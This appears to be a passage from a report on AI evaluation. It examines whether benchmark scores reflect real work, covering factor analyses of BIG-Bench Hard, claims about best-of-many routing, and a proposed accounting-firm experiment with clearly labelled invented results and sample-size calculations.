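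Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, which suggests a shared ability behind the scores. Researchers can study this with a latent factor model, which assumes that a few unobserved abilities, or factors, affect many tests. With a single factor F, and every score put on a standard scale, the model is

score on test i = λᵢ × F + errorᵢ

where the loading λᵢ is how strongly the test depends on the factor. If the errors are unrelated to each other and to F, then

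correlation between tests 1 and 2 = λ₁ × λ₂

Two tests that each have a loading of 0.8 will have a correlation of 0.64.

That happens to be the average correlation in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a February 2026 thesis by Ryan Kearns. Kearns analysed the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 sub-tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning questions. The correlation between every pair of sub-tasks was positive, ranging from 0.11 to 0.93. When he fitted an ordinary five-factor statistical model, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation the sub-tasks shared.

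Size explains part of this pattern but far from all of it. Models with more parameters tend to do better at everything, but when Kearns controlled for the number of parameters, the average correlation fell only from 0.64 to 0.48.

His alternative, the structured capabilities model, puts size and ability in separate places. In simplified form, it is

ability = w × log(number of parameters) + other influences

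expected score = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a × (ability − b)))

Here w is the effect of size, c is the score from guessing, b is the test's difficulty and a is how sharply the test separates stronger models from weaker ones. Each test also has its own error term, which can account for quirks such as an awkward answer format. In this version no single factor dominates, and the two largest explain 41% and 36% of the shared variation.

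Kearns then tested how well the model predicts results on a hidden sub-task. He hid each of the 19 sub-tasks in turn and estimated abilities from the other 18. The hidden sub-task was not completely unseen, because he used the lowest 80% of its scores to learn how it depended on those abilities before predicting the top 20%.

| Prediction from | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Structured capabilities model | 1.156 |
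| An earlier method without test-specific errors | 1.473 |
| Number of parameters alone | 3.561 |

The errors are on a transformed scale, so they aren't percentage points. The structured model beat the earlier method on 12 of the 19 sub-tasks, but the overall difference wasn't statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from a single sub-task. The improvement over predicting from size alone is much larger, which suggests that a model's scores on some tests help predict its scores on others.

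All of these tests were multiple-choice questions from one benchmark, so they are weak evidence about office work. Scores could also be correlated because developers train for many benchmarks at once. And correlation doesn't measure the size of the gap. If four models score 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% on a benchmark and 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% on work tasks, the correlation is perfect, but every model has a 50-point gap.

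Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* is easier to interpret if a shared ability underlies scores on different benchmarks. A higher index can then be good evidence that one model is more capable than another, but it doesn't show that either is ready for a particular job.

### Do single scores understate ability?

Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Frontier*, argue that the usual way of reporting benchmarks makes AI look less capable than it is. A published score normally comes from one model with one attempt per question. Different models get different questions right, and a model that fails once may succeed on another try. If a model has a 30% chance of solving a problem, and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is

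1 − (1 − 0.30)¹⁰ = 97%

The researchers gave 21 models ten attempts at each question on 16 benchmarks. They calculated the score of an ideal "router", a program that always sends a question to the model most likely to answer it correctly, and corrected for the luck of picking the best of several noisy results. The ideal router made an average of 54% fewer errors than the best single model on each benchmark. If a perfect judge could pick out a right answer from all ten attempts by every model, the reduction would be 82%.

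These percentages sound larger than the gains in accuracy because they are averages of the error reductions on each benchmark. Raising the score on the science benchmark GPQA Diamond from 94% to 99% counts as an 83% reduction in errors, and raising the score on Terminal-Bench from 40.8% to 49.0% counts as a 14% reduction. Average accuracy rose from 82.4% to 88.8% with the ideal router, and to 95.2% with the perfect judge, at about 55 times the average cost of the best single model. The paper's subtitle, "Benchmarks miss 82% of model performance", is therefore misleading.

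The perfect judge also gives credit for correct guesses. GPQA Diamond questions have four options, so at least one of 210 random answers would almost certainly be right. The 100% score with the judge is therefore almost no evidence of what the models know.

*LLMRouterBench* (2026) compared routing methods on 21 datasets with 33 models and found that they still fell far short of an ideal router. Several recent methods, including commercial routers, did not reliably beat a simple baseline. Fowler and colleagues all list an affiliation with Martian, which develops routers, so they have a commercial interest in showing that routing could bring large gains.

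The argument still holds when the user can check the work easily and reliably. A programmer with good tests can run ten attempts and keep one that passes. But a client with ten market reports has to work out which one is right, and may have commissioned the report because they couldn't judge the question themselves. More attempts would improve results on real tasks as well as benchmarks, so they need not close the gap between the two.

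### What each explanation predicts

The explanations are easier to compare when each is used to predict the results of the same changes. The predictions in the table assume that each explanation accounts for the whole gap on its own.

| Explanation | Items are fresh | Model has full context | Every requirement must be met | Model can revise with feedback | Harness improves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
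| Recalled items | Large drop | Little change | Larger drop on fresh items | Some recovery on fresh items | Little change |
| Narrow training | Little change in the old format, large drop in a new one | Little change | Larger drop in a new format | Small gain | Gain if work now resembles the benchmark |
| Missing context, no learning on the job | Little change | Large gain | Large drop without context | Large gain, lost by the next job | Gain if it adds records or memory |
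| Selection of checkable tasks | Little change | Little change | Small drop on written requirements, large on unwritten ones | Large gain from an expert, little from program tests | Little change |
| Slow adoption | No change | No change | Work as good as a professional's | Little need for it | Perhaps more use, same quality |
| Scores understate ability | Little change | Little change | Smaller drop with several attempts | Large gain | Large gain |

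A gain from feedback is weak evidence for any one explanation, because several of them predict it. Researchers can learn more by checking whether context alone produces the same gain and whether the gain lasts until the next job.

### An experiment that varies several things at once

Most studies change one factor and leave the others uncontrolled. A crossed experiment varies several factors in every combination, so researchers can see how much each matters and whether they interact. The version below varies familiarity, context and feedback, using work from an imaginary accounting firm.

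The researchers write two matched versions of each job, such as preparing a client's monthly accounts. They toss a coin to decide which version to publish and keep the other private. They also write a third version, also private, that presents the same work in a format no known benchmark uses, perhaps as a pile of scanned receipts and emails. They then wait for a new model whose developer could have trained on the published versions.

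Half of the jobs come with only the short request a busy client might send. The other half also include the client's history, the firm's rules and a description of finished work. After the first attempt, half of the jobs get comments from an accountant. For the rest, the model is told to check its work and resubmit it, so that the benefit of feedback can't be explained by the second try alone.

Two accountants grade each final result without knowing which conditions applied. They score it against a list of requirements, with partial credit, and decide whether they would send the work to the client unchanged. In the invented results below, the main figure is the acceptance rate and the figure in brackets is the average partial credit.

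| Type of job | Short request, no feedback | Full context, no feedback | Short request, feedback | Full context, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 40% (80%) | 60% (88%) | 52% (85%) | 70% (92%) |
| Private, same format | 36% (78%) | 56% (86%) | 48% (83%) | 66% (90%) |
| Private, new format | 26% (72%) | 46% (81%) | 38% (78%) | 56% (86%) |

In this example, full context raises acceptance by 18 to 20 points, feedback by 10 to 12, and a familiar format by 10. Publishing the job raises it by only 4. These results would support missing context as the largest of the causes tested, with narrow training next and recall a minor one. Scoring with partial credit also ranks context first, but full context then adds only 7 to 9 points, and even the worst group looks fairly successful.

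If acceptance were 70% on published jobs and 40% on both kinds of private job, whatever the context, recall would be the best explanation. If acceptance were equal for the two groups in the usual format and dropped sharply only in the new format, narrow training would fit better. If context helped on private jobs but not on published ones, that would suggest the model had memorised the background information along with the published jobs.

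The accountants should record why they reject each result, to test the idea that benchmarks favour checkable work. Suppose the model gets 98% partial credit but only half of its work is acceptable. If most of the complaints are about judgement or emphasis, automatic checks are missing much of what the client needs. If most of the rejected work broke a written rule, the model's problem is meeting every requirement at once.

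If accountants given the same short requests did no better than the model, and firms still rarely used it, slow adoption would be a plausible explanation for the gap. The researchers could check whether the original scores understated the model's ability by repeating all the tests with a better harness. To test learning on the job, they could have the model and some new employees each do 20 jobs in a row for the same client, and let them keep notes.

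### How many jobs it would take

Suppose the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between acceptance rates of 45% and 55%, at the usual 5% significance level. With independent jobs, the number needed in each of the two groups is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.45 × 0.55 + 0.55 × 0.45] / 0.10² = 388

or about 390.

Comparing any two of the three types of job therefore takes about 1,170 jobs in total, or roughly 98 in each of the 12 groups. The same jobs can be used for the other comparisons. Because 585 of them have full context and 585 don't, the experiment can detect a smaller effect of context, about 8 points. Detecting an interaction, such as context helping 10 points more with feedback than without it, takes about four times as many jobs as detecting an overall 10-point effect.

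The experiment would probably miss the hypothetical 4-point effect of publication, because detecting it would take about 2,450 jobs per group. A result of "no significant effect" would therefore not rule out a modest amount of recall.

Pairing reduces the number. The researchers can run the same job with and without context, as long as the model remembers nothing between runs. Only jobs whose results differ between the two runs help to tell the conditions apart. If s is the share of such jobs and d is the difference to detect, the number of pairs needed is roughly

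n = 7.84 × s / d²

If 20% of jobs succeed only with context and 10% succeed only without it, s is 0.30 and d is 0.10. About 235 jobs, each run twice, are then enough. Pairing helps less when testing for familiarity, because the published and private versions are similar jobs, not identical ones.

### What the experiment could not settle

Expert grading would be expensive. If two accountants each spend 45 minutes on each of 1,170 results and charge $100 an hour, grading costs about $175,000. If one accountant also comments on half of the first drafts, spending the same time on each, that adds about $44,000. These rates are invented, and the total covers one model and leaves out the cost of writing the jobs.

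The jobs would also lose their value as models improved. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, express an item's power to distinguish between leading models as

φ(difficulty − capability) × (1 − exposure)

where φ is largest when the item's difficulty matches the models' capability. Exposure runs from 0 to 1 and includes both leaked items and training aimed at the benchmark. An item that every model solves, or none does, can't separate them. Esposito and Zhang assume that replacing such items gets more expensive at an increasing rate, because fewer and fewer people can write hard enough ones. This seems plausible for research mathematics, but may be less true of everyday office work that models fail for lack of context.

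The formula combines the two kinds of exposure that the experiment is meant to separate, and outsiders can't verify either. If the developer never trained on the published jobs, the comparison would show no recall even if the model readily memorises its training data. A private job may leak when researchers send it to a company's model. The "new" format may already be common in training data that the developer bought, possibly from the same accountants who wrote the test.

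A developer could test for memorisation by training a model twice, changing only whether its data includes the published jobs. This would be very expensive with a leading model. A smaller model would be cheaper, but it might memorise less, so the result might not apply to leading models.
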